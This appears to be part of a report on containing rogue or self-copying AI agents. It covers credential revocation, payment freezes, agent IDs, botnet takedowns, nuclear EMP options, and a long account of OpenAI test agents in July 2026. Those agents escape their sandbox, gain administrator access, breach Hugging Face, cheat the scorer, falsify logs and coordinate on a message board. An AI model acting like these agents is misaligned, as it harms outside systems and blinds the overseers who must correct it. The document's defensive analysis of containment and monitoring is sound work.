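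Finally, a state that makes its own chips could leave out the licence check. Proponents reply that only a few companies, led by TSMC in Taiwan, can make the most advanced chips, so a small group of countries could require the check in all such chips. Ansari warns that this advantage may be temporary. Some assessments put Chinese chip makers generations behind in key areas, while others describe Chinese chips as close to matching recent Western designs. Ansari also cites a game-theoretic study that found that excessively strict export controls can backfire by encouraging a rival to develop its own chips.

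## Withdrawing accounts, network access and money

A bank or a model provider can close an account within minutes, while a chip licence might take days to run out. Closing an account leaves the agent's machine running and its files intact, but the agent loses a service it acts through or the money that pays for its machine.

### Cutting an agent off from its services

Agents use several kinds of credential, and revoking one may leave the others working. An API key is a string of characters that gives a program access to a service until someone deletes it. An OAuth grant lets a user share part of an account, such as a calendar, without giving away the password. An SSH key gives access to a remote server, and an authenticated session is a login that is already open. If a mailbox's owner changes the password, an existing grant or session may keep working.

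An agent with enough access may also have created credentials of its own. Responders therefore have to find every credential it could have obtained, which may be many more than its operator gave it. If an agent holds five credentials and responders have an independent 90% chance of finding each, they will find all five only 59% of the time. Revoking them all at once also helps, because an agent that loses one credential may be able to use another to create replacements.

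Closing the account with the model provider is more decisive against a copy that rents its model, but the account may belong to somebody else. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* describes criminals who attack computers automatically with sets of AI agents originally built for legitimate security testing. The criminals often run these agents on open-weight models or buy access to closed models from illegal resellers. A provider that sees only the reseller's accounts may not know which requests come from which agent. The security firm Infrawatch found these tools on 8,105 host machines, so shutting them all down would take a lot of work even with a complete list of addresses.

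Websites and services that agents use can limit access without identifying anyone. In advice published on 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, recommended limiting the number of requests from each account, key and session. It also recommended restricting sign-ups from disposable email addresses and planting "honeytokens", decoys such as fake credentials that no legitimate user would come across. An agent that tries one reveals itself and uses up some of its limited attempts.

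A network operator can refuse traffic to or from an agent's internet address. This is quick but imprecise, because many users may share an address and an agent can move to a new one. An allowlist instead blocks everything except approved destinations. Nobody has to know where a misbehaving agent will go next, but only the operator of the agent's own network can impose an allowlist.

Domain names are another point of control, because software usually finds a server by its name. The organisation that manages a name can delete it or redirect it to a computer run by investigators, known as a sinkhole. A sinkhole stops traffic from reaching its destination and records the address of every machine that tries to connect. It would work against copies of an AI agent only if they relied on a particular name, for example to exchange messages. Copies that left messages for each other on a popular website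 would be harder to cut off, since few people would agree to take down the whole site.

### Freezing an agent's money

A card company can refuse an agent's next payment, but a server the agent has already paid for keeps running until the rental period ends. An agent with savings can also keep renting servers after its income stops. At the prices in the Palisade test, 10,000 dollars would keep one copy of Qwen3.6-27B running on a rented processor for seven to fourteen months. Cutting off an agent's income would therefore take a long time to stop it unless someone also froze its savings.

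Whether an agent's money can be frozen depends on its type. Banks can freeze accounts and sometimes recover payments. The companies that issue the largest stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies tied to the dollar, can freeze the tokens held at a particular address. Nobody can freeze bitcoin that an agent controls with its own key, although an exchange can refuse to convert it into dollars.

Some evidence suggests that payments can be a good place to intervene. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko and colleagues bought goods advertised in spam email and traced who processed the payments. Three banks handled payments for more than 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study. The sellers could replace a domain name or server cheaply, but finding another bank willing to take card payments was much harder. An AI agent that sold goods or services for card payments would face the same difficulty.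 An agent that only had to pay for a server would have more ways to pay, including a stolen card.

Reversing payments would help with transactions that went through before the agent lost access. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) propose "rollbacks", standard ways to void or undo what an agent has done. Banks already void fraudulent transactions, and US law lets cardholders dispute them. Merchants might resist a wider system because they couldn't be sure a sale was final. Easy reversals could also make developers and users less careful, since someone else would bear the cost of their mistakes. Chan and colleagues suggest charging users an insurance premium for access to rollbacks, or making them pay part of each loss.

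### Telling one agent from another

All these measures require someone to know which account, address or payment belongs to the agent. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving each running instance of an AI system an identifier. An instance is roughly one user's conversation or task, with its own history. The identifier would link to information such as a description of the system and a record of past incidents.

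In one hypothetical case, an agent that recommends films and products to its user malfunctions and starts spamming forums and overloading websites. Each website can revoke the agent's key and block its address, but the agent can move on to others, and nobody knows that all the complaints concern the same agent. If the agent had an ID, the websites could report it to its deployer, the company that runs it. After several reports about the same ID, the deployer could investigate and shut the agent down.

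IDs could also link an agent to the agents it creates. In another example from Chan and colleagues, a user launches an agent that starts several others, possibly through different companies, and has them make scam phone calls. The telephone company records each caller's ID, and investigators follow the links back to the original agent and its user. The police could also trace the internet addresses, so Chan and colleagues claim only that IDs might save time.

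An ID is useful only if others can check it. Someone might alter an ID on its way to a website, invent one and claim that a reputable company issued it, or attach a genuine ID to a different agent. Encrypted connections address the first problem and digital signatures the second. The third requires a secure link between the ID and what the agent sends. If that link fails, a website could block an innocent user's agent while the culprit continues operating. Chan and colleagues therefore advise investigators not to treat IDs as conclusive evidence.

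*Infrastructure for AI Agents* adds three related tools. Identity binding ties an agent to a person or company that can answer for it. The name need not be public, since a trusted intermediary could hold it and release it when there was a legal reason. Certificates would vouch for facts about an agent, such as which tools it can use, and the issuer could revoke them. Agent channels would separate agents' traffic from everyone else's, so a bank could suspend all agents during an outbreak without interrupting its human customers. To attract agents to these channels, services could allow more requests there than on ordinary websites. Chan and colleagues think this may need to happen soon, because agents are getting better at using websites built for people.

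A certificate may not indicate trustworthiness if its issuer is careless. The company TrustARC certified websites' privacy policies but often didn't check them, and a 2009 study that Chan and colleagues cite found that the certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than the others. Careless certification of AI agents could have the same effect, since people with the most to hide would benefit most from a certificate.

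Agents operating without IDs are a bigger problem for containment. *IDs for AI Systems* recommends that websites continue to serve these agents, perhaps with tighter limits. That is reasonable while the idea is new, but a rogue copy could leave out its ID and only be slowed down. Making IDs compulsory everywhere would threaten users' privacy and might shut out people who run agents on their own machines. Chan and colleagues would instead focus on IDs for risky activities, such as large financial transfers and contacting people. A copy that only pays to rent a server would probably stay below any threshold for large transfers.

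*Infrastructure for AI Agents* acknowledges that no intermediary can monitor agents that people run locally. It suggests collecting incident reports from those who deal with these agents, though a report about an anonymous agent may contain little that investigators can use.

*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes a way to trace an agent that hasn't been registered, using canaries, which are pieces of content that the agent takes in and the model's vendor can later search for in its records. A simple canary is a distinctive string of words, and detection was nearly perfect when nobody was trying to evade it. A semantic canary carries its signal in the meaning, so it survives paraphrasing, and filtering out or corrupting the content that carries it also makes the agent worse at its task. A victim could use this method to trace an unknown agent to the account behind it, which the vendor could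 then close. The method doesn't work on a copy that runs its own weights, because there are no vendor records to search.

### Emergency controls for an organisation's own agents

The NCSC published interim advice on 20 August 2026 after several incidents in which AI models acted without authorisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that organisations should always be able to "pull the plug" on an agent immediately. They should also be able to cut its network access and its connection to the model, because stopping the agent's process may not be enough.

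Much of the advice is about making such a stop possible in advance. Each agent should have only the permissions its task requires and its own identity, separate from any employee's. Otherwise, revoking the agent's access could lock out an employee, or an agent might keep working through an employee's account. Credentials should expire as soon as practical. A proxy, a program that sits between the agent and the service, can add the credential to each request so that the agent never sees it and can't take it along if it escapes.

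The NCSC also describes four levels of network restriction, ranging from letting the agent connect to anything to giving it no outside connection and running its model on the organisation's own hardware. Named people should be responsible for each agent. Turner notes that organisations may want to run early experiments during office hours, when more people are around to watch.

Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* reports a recommendation that organisations make their agents' activity as easy as possible for others to recognise. They could use internet addresses that anyone can look up, or add identifying information to messages. This would mainly help outsiders, because a company under attack by someone else's agent would know whom to call. Only organisations that want to be identified will do this, so it would help with accidents more than with deliberate misuse.

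The advice depends on organisations setting up these controls before anything goes wrong. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer at the NCSC, said that relying on detection after an incident would not be enough. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with British, American, Canadian and New Zealand agencies, suggests that organisations also consider lower-risk alternatives to agents, including eliminating low-value tasks.

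Security companies now sell "agent kill switches", which typically revoke an agent's credentials, end its sessions or isolate it from the network. They work only inside the customer's own systems, and someone still has to identify the right agent. They can't stop an agent that the customer's security tools haven't discovered. In IT Brew's *7 tried-and-true controls for agentic AI*, Meghan Hollis, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, says that these tools should be able to discover every agent in an organisation at any time.

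### Seizing a botnet's orders

The longest record of attempts to cut off software on other people's computers comes from botnets, networks of hijacked computers that take orders from criminals or spies. For about two decades, defenders have tried to shut them down, mostly by interfering with the channels that carry those orders.

Conficker, a worm that appeared in November 2008, infected millions of Windows computers. Every day, each infected computer used the date to calculate a list of 250 domain names and checked them for instructions. Whoever ran the worm could calculate the same list and needed to register only one of the names to send instructions. Security researchers also worked out the method, and a coalition called the Conficker Working Group began registering or blocking the names in advance.

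A new version of the worm then generated 50,000 names a day, spread over more than 100 national and general domains. Each infected computer tried 500 of them, so about 1% of the computers would have tried any one name the coalition missed. The coalition persuaded domain registries around the world to block most of the names. But infected computers could now also pass software directly to each other, and in April 2009 the criminals used this route to install spam software and a fake antivirus program on some of them.

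Apart from this, the blocking mostly worked, and the criminals eventually abandoned the worm. But blocking did not remove it from infected computers. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) used sinkhole records to track the cleanup and found that nearly a million computers still had the worm six years after defenders took control of the domain names. National campaigns to help people clean their computers had no visible effect, and Conficker disappeared more slowly than people replaced computers running Windows XP. Some internet providers may have seen no reason to contact customers about a worm that no longer did anything.

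The GameOver Zeus malware, which stole banking passwords, had no central server to seize. Infected computers relayed commands to each other and used a list of 1,000 domain names a week as a backup. In 2014, the US Department of Justice estimated that the malware had infected between 500,000 and 1 million computers and caused more than $100 million in losses.

Taking down one route would have left the other open, so the FBI and its partners attacked both at once in mid-2014. They manipulated the list of other infected computers that each machine kept, so that it communicated only with servers the defenders controlled, and they blocked the backup names. That July, the Department of Justice told a court that all or nearly all of the active infected computers were no longer under the criminals' control. The number of infected computers had fallen by only 31%, so the defenders had taken control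 of the botnet before most of its victims removed the software.

A new version of GameOver Zeus appeared within weeks but never reached the size of the original. The United States charged a Russian, Evgeniy Bogachev, with running the botnet and offered three million dollars for information leading to his arrest, but nobody has caught him.

### Removing most of the servers

TrickBot, malware that stole passwords and was used to deliver ransomware, had infected more than a million computers by October 2020. Microsoft obtained a US court order against the servers that controlled TrickBot and worked with internet providers in other countries to disable them. It initially identified 69 servers and disabled 62. By 18 October, TrickBot's operators had tried to add 59 more, and Microsoft had disabled all but one, bringing the total to 120 of 128 servers, or 94%.

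The operation did not end the TrickBot botnet, because the operators were still free to add servers and the software remained on the victims' computers. The security company Check Point ranked TrickBot as the most widespread malicious software in February 2021, four months after the operation. The operators shut down its servers themselves in early 2022, after moving on to other software.

However, Microsoft had the more limited aim of protecting the US election in November 2020 from ransomware, so a disruption of a few weeks was useful. The operation slowed the botnet at the right time without stopping it.

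### Taking command and deleting the software

Emotet spread mainly through email attachments and sold access to infected computers to other criminals. The Department of Justice put the number of infections at more than 1.6 million. In January 2021, police from eight countries took control of its several hundred servers in a coordinated operation. Emotet had three separate groups of servers, and any group left running could have helped rebuild the others.

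The police then used Emotet's own update system to replace the software on infected computers with a version that contacted police servers. This version was programmed to uninstall itself three months later, on 25 April 2021, and did so. The delay gave companies time to look for other malicious software that Emotet had installed, which the uninstaller did not remove.

Emotet returned that November, when computers infected with TrickBot began to install a new version of it. The operation against TrickBot had been incomplete, which helped Emotet recover. Ukrainian police had identified two people who allegedly maintained Emotet's servers, but its leaders remained free and evidently still had the program.

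The FBI went further with the PlugX malware. According to the Department of Justice, hackers working for the Chinese government used it to steal information. One version spread through USB drives and received commands from a single internet address that its operators seemed to have abandoned. In September 2023, the French security company Sekoia acquired that address for seven dollars. Between 90,000 and 100,000 internet addresses contacted it every day.

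PlugX included a command to delete itself, so whoever controlled the address could remove it. After French investigators and Sekoia worked out how to do this, the FBI tested the command to make sure it affected nothing else on a computer. The FBI obtained the first of nine warrants in August 2024 and announced in January 2025 that it had deleted PlugX from about 4,258 US computers. Internet providers notified the owners. The command couldn't reach computers that were offline, and an infected USB drive could reinstall PlugX.

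### What made a takedown last

| Botnet | Control of its orders | Cleaning of infected computers | Main operators | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conficker | Defenders blocked most of the domain names | Left to the owners, and very slow | Free | Abandoned, but still on nearly a million computers after six years |
| GameOver Zeus | Defenders took both routes at once | Left to the owners, down 31% within weeks | One charged, still free | A smaller successor |
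| TrickBot | Microsoft and partners disabled 94% of known servers | Little | Free | Active for more than a year |
| Emotet | Police took over the servers together | Police deleted the software remotely | Free | Back after ten months |
| PlugX (US computers) | Defenders acquired the only address | The FBI deleted the software remotely | Free | No known revival of this version |

In the short term, controlling the commands sent to infected computers seems to have mattered most. TrickBot's operators never completely lost contact with theirs, and they recovered fastest. In the GameOver Zeus and Emotet cases, gaining control involved acting against every communication route at once.

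Removing malware from infected computers had a less obvious effect. Emotet came back even though police had deleted it from the computers they could reach, while Conficker's operators never made much use of the computers that nobody cleaned. Whether a botnet returned depended largely on whether its operators wanted to rebuild it and had the means. After a cleanup they had to find new victims, but Emotet's operators could readily get them through TrickBot.

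None of the five operations led to the arrest of the main operators, so they can't show how much difference arrests make. DNSChanger, a botnet that redirected its victims' web traffic, offers some evidence. In November 2011, Estonian police arrested six people accused of running it, and it did not return. More than four million computers had used the criminals' servers to look up internet addresses, and switching those servers off would have cut the victims off from most of the internet. A court therefore authorised replacement servers, which ran until July 2012, when more than 200,000 computers were still infected.

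Five or six cases, chosen because they are well known, can't establish a general rule. The comparison also leaves out what the criminals did next. Some of TrickBot's operators moved to other ransomware groups, so a botnet's business may continue after its name disappears.

### From botnets to AI agents

An infected computer that receives no orders usually does little harm, which is why nearly a million leftover Conficker infections caused no disaster. An AI agent with its own weights could choose its next task without outside orders, so seizing its communication channel would not make it harmless. Cleaning the computers it runs on therefore matters much more than it did for botnets.

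Copies that rent their model are easier to control than botnets in some ways. They can do nothing without their provider, whereas Conficker could keep infecting computers without orders. The provider could also act as a sinkhole, leaving the first suspicious account open and watching long enough to find the other accounts and server addresses, then cutting them all off together. The copies might do more damage in the meantime, so this would make sense only if the provider could limit what they did.

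A provider could also try something like the Emotet uninstaller. Because it controls the model's answers, it could send ones that made the harness cancel its open tasks and delete the copy's files. Nobody appears to have tested this against self-copying agents, and it would raise the same legal questions as the FBI's deletions, since the files may be on an innocent person's computer. It wouldn't work on a copy that had switched to another model. Nor could a copy with its own weights be deleted remotely, unless its harness had a security flaw or its creator had built in a remote command.

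The lack of a human operator both hinders and helps responders. Nobody can be arrested or frightened into giving up, and no criminal will lose interest because another scheme pays better. The agents would rebuild by themselves, perhaps much faster than the TrickBot gang replaced its servers. But if an AI population had no human backers and responders found every copy, nobody would be left to rebuild it. Emotet, by contrast, returned because people outside the botnet still had the program and wanted to use it. Removing every copy would be a more complete success than most botnet takedowns achieved, but responders could never be certain they had found the last one, and a person could still launch a similar agent from public weights.

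The greatest difference between botnets and AI agents is probably speed. Sixteen months passed between Sekoia acquiring the PlugX address and the FBI's announcement, even though the software's operators had stopped using it. The Palisade agents could copy themselves within an hour. Botnet defenders could spend months studying a program before acting, because its behaviour changed only when its operators updated it. To withdraw AI agents' access on the first day, providers, banks and registries would need to agree in advance what evidence they require and whom to contact.

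## What it took to stop the OpenAI agents in July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into servers at Hugging Face, an AI hosting company. Nobody has reported that the agents copied their own model to other machines, so this was not the kind of outbreak the earlier arithmetic describes. But both companies published detailed accounts of how they tried to cut the agents off.

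In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must attack flawed software and retrieve a hidden string of characters as proof. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the most its models could do. Each agent worked in its own sandbox without internet access but could fetch software from Artifactory, a package service that OpenAI ran internally. According to OpenAI's August technical report, an experimental model never intended for release did most of the damage, with some help from GPT-5.6 Sol. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. Agents that couldn't solve their task looked for ways to cheat, first inside OpenAI's network and then outside it.

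### A repair that lasted two days

OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, but in May they began using Artifactory as a message board to leave notes for each other. An internal team saw an agent using it in late May, and noticed agents reaching the internet without permission. On 26 June, agents gained administrator access to Artifactory. The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about agents scanning the research network. The staff on call traced the scanning to ExploitGym and found the message board, but advised that nobody needed to stop the test.

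Late on 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded Artifactory, which went down. Responders investigating the outage found that agents had administrator access. On 5 July they took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials, and at 01:16 UTC on 6 July they brought a rebuilt version online with the known flaw fixed. The rebuild also erased the message board, though the response leaders did not yet understand how important the board was. OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), and resumed the tests on 7 July.

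At 00:06 on 8 July, an agent reached the internet again. By that afternoon, agents had set up a new message board. The repair had lasted just under 47 hours, and the tests were not running for all of that time.

After OpenAI withdrew some credentials and blocked some routes, the agents found other routes that did not need those credentials. They still had the same unsolved tasks and package service. OpenAI had also trained the experimental model while the first message board existed, so the model may have learned that looking for other agents helps, and revoking credentials would not undo that learning.

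The number of agents made another escape more likely. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the new test runs launched tens of thousands of agents. As a hypothetical example, if each of 20,000 agents had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a new route, there would be an 86% chance that at least one found it. That agent could then share the route with the others on a message board.

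### Hugging Face shuts out an unknown intruder

Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's own timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, including preparations on another company's servers. The agents first extracted data from Hugging Face itself early on Saturday, 11 July. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) reports 7,677 actions for that day, or about 320 an hour.

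Several of Hugging Face's security tools picked up signs of the intrusion but ranked the alerts too low for anyone to connect them quickly. A system that uses language models to sort alerts eventually connected them. On Thursday, 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) dated the detection to "earlier this week", so the agents probably operated without interference for much of the weekend.

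The responders closed the flaws the agents had used, rebuilt the affected servers and replaced the stolen credentials. The agents changed routes and rebuilt their access whenever defenders closed one path, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face*. The responders couldn't seize a command server, as defenders have with some botnets, because the agents passed their commands through public websites, including Hugging Face's own. The agents' last recorded action came at 14:14 UTC on 13 July, after the security team had cut off network access.

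It was difficult to work out which credentials the agents had stolen because they had encrypted much of what they took. noze reports that a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets. Hugging Face tried to analyse the logs with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines and finished in hours an analysis that it says would usually take days. Hugging Face advises other defenders to have such a model ready before they need it.

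It is unclear how much Hugging Face's actions helped end the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents' runs had ended early on 12 July, for reasons they could not determine. The agents' activity at Hugging Face fell by about half that day and fell further the next. Cutting off network access closed the remaining routes, but the number of active agents was already dwindling.

When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it didn't know which model was responsible or who was running it. It could shut the agents out, but it didn't know whom to ask to turn them off, and they kept attacking OpenAI's own research systems until 19 July. Schneier argues that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have been an international crisis. Before anyone knew the source, a victim could also have blamed the wrong country.

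### Ten days of shutting down

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer wanting to know whether its own data was safe. At 12:03 UTC on Sunday, 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual activity involving Artifactory accounts. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from a company store, including credentials for the monitoring tool, and created another administrator account.

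On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them because of the intrusion. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, this exchange was how OpenAI realised that its own agents were the intruder. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation. The two companies might have made the link on 17 July if they had compared such details then, although OpenAI's report does not say when Hugging Face found the name.

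Stopping the agents took many separate steps.

| Date | What OpenAI did | What the agents lost |
|---|---|---|
| 19 July | Began stopping the active ExploitGym runs | The agents at work that day |
| 20 July | Terminated six pods (groups of running programs) that agents had started | Programs running outside their sandboxes |
| 20 July | Disabled 311 repositories used for messages | Shared notes, tools and credentials |
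| 20 July | Removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created | Administrator access through those accounts |
| 20 July | Blocked ExploitGym from starting at all | A supply of new agents |
| 20 July | Denied outbound traffic from research workloads | Their routes to the internet |
| From 20 July | Blocked access to Artifactory, then removed it from the research environment | The service they had misused since spring |
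| By 23 July | Shut down workloads using the experimental model's family and locked away its weights | Most or all of the running model |
| 25 July | Stopped all training and inference (running a finished model) for the model and its derivatives | Anything still running, and any successors |
| 29 July | Shut down another checkpoint, a saved version from the same family | The last known version in use |

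OpenAI's report does not describe the workloads still running on 25 July, two days after staff had reported them shut down. Although these were its own models, the company did not find the last checkpoint in use until 29 July, ten days after the alarm of 19 July. That checkpoint had little traffic, which may be why nobody had found it sooner.

An outsider could not have done most of this. The model ran on infrastructure that OpenAI controlled, so the company could have shut everything down at once if the smaller steps had failed. The programs that agents had planted on Hugging Face's servers mostly fetched and carried out commands, and without the model they no longer received any. A copy of the model running on someone else's processors would have survived every step in the table. The incident therefore can't show whether outsiders can contain a copy that runs beyond its maker's control.

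### What earlier agents left for later ones

Stopping the runs halted the agents working that afternoon, but later agents could have used what those agents left behind. This had already happened earlier on 19 July, when agents based on a different experimental model, in a separate test run, found a key that earlier agents had stolen and left in a readable part of Artifactory. The key let them issue themselves new administrator credentials. Deleting the old accounts would have achieved little while the key still worked, and stopping only the first model would have left agents based on the second able to use it.

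Similarly, the message board let new agents read what earlier agents had tried and pick up working credentials, so ending an agent's run did not end its project. Agents had also stored altered software in Artifactory under a trusted name. OpenAI found no sign that anything ran it, but a program started days later could have fetched it even if no agent was active. The company therefore rebuilt whole systems instead of only deleting what it had found.

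Some of what the agents left behind was outside OpenAI's network. They used an account at a storage service, which OpenAI calls Organization 1, to hold stolen credentials and attack programs. They began using it on 9 July, and OpenAI identified it only after the alarm ten days later. OpenAI then had to have public files there removed while keeping copies as evidence. The agents attacked Hugging Face from a program belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company. Hugging Face's responders recovered some of the agents' logs from that program, which let them reconstruct much of the attack.

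Hugging Face is the only outside party that OpenAI's account describes as detecting the July intrusion itself, and it may have missed an earlier incident. On 26 May, agents in a separate run used exposed credentials of Hugging Face users to create a repository and set up a program there that relayed internet requests. OpenAI has found no connection between this and the July break-in, and neither company's account mentions anyone at Hugging Face noticing it at the time. Hugging Face users constantly upload datasets and programs, so the company would have had little reason to investigate another upload.

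### Inside the agents' message board

METR and Redwood Research, an organisation that studies how to control AI systems, sent three people to OpenAI for a total of six days in July and August. They examined about 1,300 transcripts of agents' reasoning and actions and more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents used this board between 8 and 13 July and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

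Removing the most active agents would probably not have stopped the others. The agent that set up the board passed its notes to a successor with the same task, which assigned work to hundreds of agents. While it was active, this successor sent about 10% of all assignments on the board. The group would have been less organised without it, but other agents sent the rest of the assignments.

The agents also used words such as HOLD and STOP to coordinate, and often obeyed them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes one agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code at Hugging Face, then went ahead after another agent wrote GO. Since the agents did little to check who was giving instructions, responders might have been able to post a stop message of their own. Nobody reports having tried this, and it would not have worked on every agent, because one complained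 on the board that another had ignored its requests to pause.

Responders also could not count on the agents to stop once they had the answers. Hugging Face believed that the agents had broken in to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden strings without solving the tasks. They broke in mainly to learn how the scoring worked, in case the scorer detected the cheating. OpenAI's scorer did not check for cheating, so the attack could not have improved their results.

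Some other agents read the board, recognised that the group was attacking real systems and declined to join. A few acted to stop the transfer of private data. But the refusals made little difference, because 700 others were willing to take part.

The investigation was only partly independent. OpenAI chose the period it covered and could remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators say that any removal important to their conclusions is disclosed in the report. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. There was so much material that they had to rely on AI agents for much of the reading, and they describe these agents as often unreliable. They did not examine how OpenAI responded, so the figures for the shutdown come from OpenAI alone.

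About 7% of the transcripts also contained false records, because agents had found a way to make one command look like another. Wijk and colleagues saw only small-scale uses of this method, and OpenAI says the tampering it observed did not affect the logs its monitors see. If agents could alter those logs, responders might believe a stop had worked when it had not.

### Pausing first

OpenAI has since changed how it handles alarms. Under the new procedure, AI monitors read a model's reasoning and actions during training and tests. The company wants them to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the people paged can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. On 27 June, by contrast, staff let the test continue after finding the cause of the alarm.

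At their average pace on 11 July, the agents would take about 160 actions at Hugging Face in half an hour, enough to do some harm. But they needed nearly 13 hours to get from running commands on one server to controlling several groups of servers, so pausing them even after an hour's delay would have prevented much of the damage.

OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the agents stated many of their intentions in their reasoning and the monitors did not cover these tests at the time. But OpenAI made this assessment after using what it learned from the incident to make the monitors better at catching this kind of behaviour, so a new kind of misbehaviour would be a harder test.

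An earlier alarm would also have helped only if somebody had acted on it. People at OpenAI had noticed the agents' activity in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July. In June, the staff on call knew about the message board but advised that the test could continue. The tests stopped for a time in early July, but OpenAI resumed them before the people leading the response understood what the message board meant. The 30-minute rule applies only to the most severe alerts, and in August OpenAI was still deciding which behaviours should count as severe. If it classed a similar network scan as minor, the test could continue as it did in June.

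The agents got another opportunity when OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July, so restarting needs as much care as stopping. The company says its new rules will specify who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. It is also building a tool to stop tests across the company by type of agent or task, which could spare responders some of the searching they did in July. OpenAI now requires the monitoring for training and tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold on 26 August.

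The alarms on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all fell on a weekend, as did most of the intrusion at Hugging Face. Following the British advice to run early experiments during office hours would have made a quick response easier, but a test that runs for days may not fit in a working week. OpenAI is working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers a page, and eventually wants severe cases to trigger a shutdown without a human decision. Such a shutdown would also have to disable the accounts, keys and messages that agents had left behind, or the next test could start with them still in place.

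## Last resorts against an AI spread across the world

OpenAI could stop its agents in July 2026 because it controlled the computers that ran their model. Responders would not have that control if copies of an AI system were running in dozens of countries on machines that nobody had listed. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three measures for this case: setting off nuclear weapons high above the ground to damage electronics, shutting down the internet, and using other AI systems to fight the rogue one.

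Vermeer, a scientist at the US research organisation RAND, chose these measures because each might reach the whole world and the United States might be able to carry it out alone at short notice. These criteria ruled out milder measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, though he thinks those would probably be better wherever responders know what to target. He assumes an AI that is integrated with important systems, can keep running without human maintenance and threatens people on a large scale. In Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI*, he says an extinction-level catastrophe is unlikely, but lesser losses of control are likely enough to prepare for.

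### Nuclear explosions above the atmosphere

A nuclear weapon that explodes above the atmosphere may cause no blast damage on the ground, but its gamma rays hit the air below and knock electrons out of atoms. The Earth's magnetic field bends the paths of these electrons, and together they give off a powerful electromagnetic pulse. *The Early-Time (E1) High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP)* (Savage, Gilbert and Radasky, 2010) explains that the first part of the pulse, called E1, often peaks within a few nanoseconds and lasts about a microsecond. A later part, E3, is much slower and mainly threatens the power grid.

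E1 damages electronics by creating high voltages in anything that conducts. At the standard peak of 50,000 volts per metre, a one-centimetre antenna picks up 500 volts, which may be enough to destroy small components. Longer cables pick up more. Inside a windowless building with metal siding, the field is a tenth as strong, so the same antenna would pick up only 50 volts. Vermeer thinks large data centres may be especially well shielded, although they are probably the main targets. A pulse might therefore do more damage to a computer in a wooden house than to one in a data centre.

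The pulse reaches every place with a direct line of sight to the explosion. For an explosion at height h above an Earth of radius R, that is an area of

A = 2πR² × h/(R + h)

An explosion at 100 kilometres would therefore expose 3.9 million square kilometres, about half the area of the contiguous United States, and one at 400 kilometres would expose 15 million. But the field on the ground weakens as the height increases. Even below 100 kilometres, most of the exposed area receives less than half the peak field. Vermeer estimates that only about 100,000 square kilometres would receive more than three quarters of it.

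Vermeer calculates that, at that strength, it would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions to cover the contiguous United States and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. By the same arithmetic, covering all of the world's land would take about 1,500, close to the 1,550 deployed strategic warheads that the New START treaty allowed the United States before the treaty expired in February 2026. Missiles could reach their positions within about half an hour, but the explosions would have to be spaced out to let the atmosphere recover, and Vermeer doesn't know how long that takes. An AI could use the gaps to move copies of itself to places not yet hit.

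Nobody knows how much damage modern electronics would suffer. In the 1962 Starfish Prime test, the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton weapon 400 kilometres above the Pacific, and the pulse knocked out streetlights and telephone service in Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometres away. Equipment at the time often used vacuum tubes and heavy metal cases. Modern electronics are smaller and in many ways more vulnerable, but they often have some protection against static electricity, which would also help against E1.

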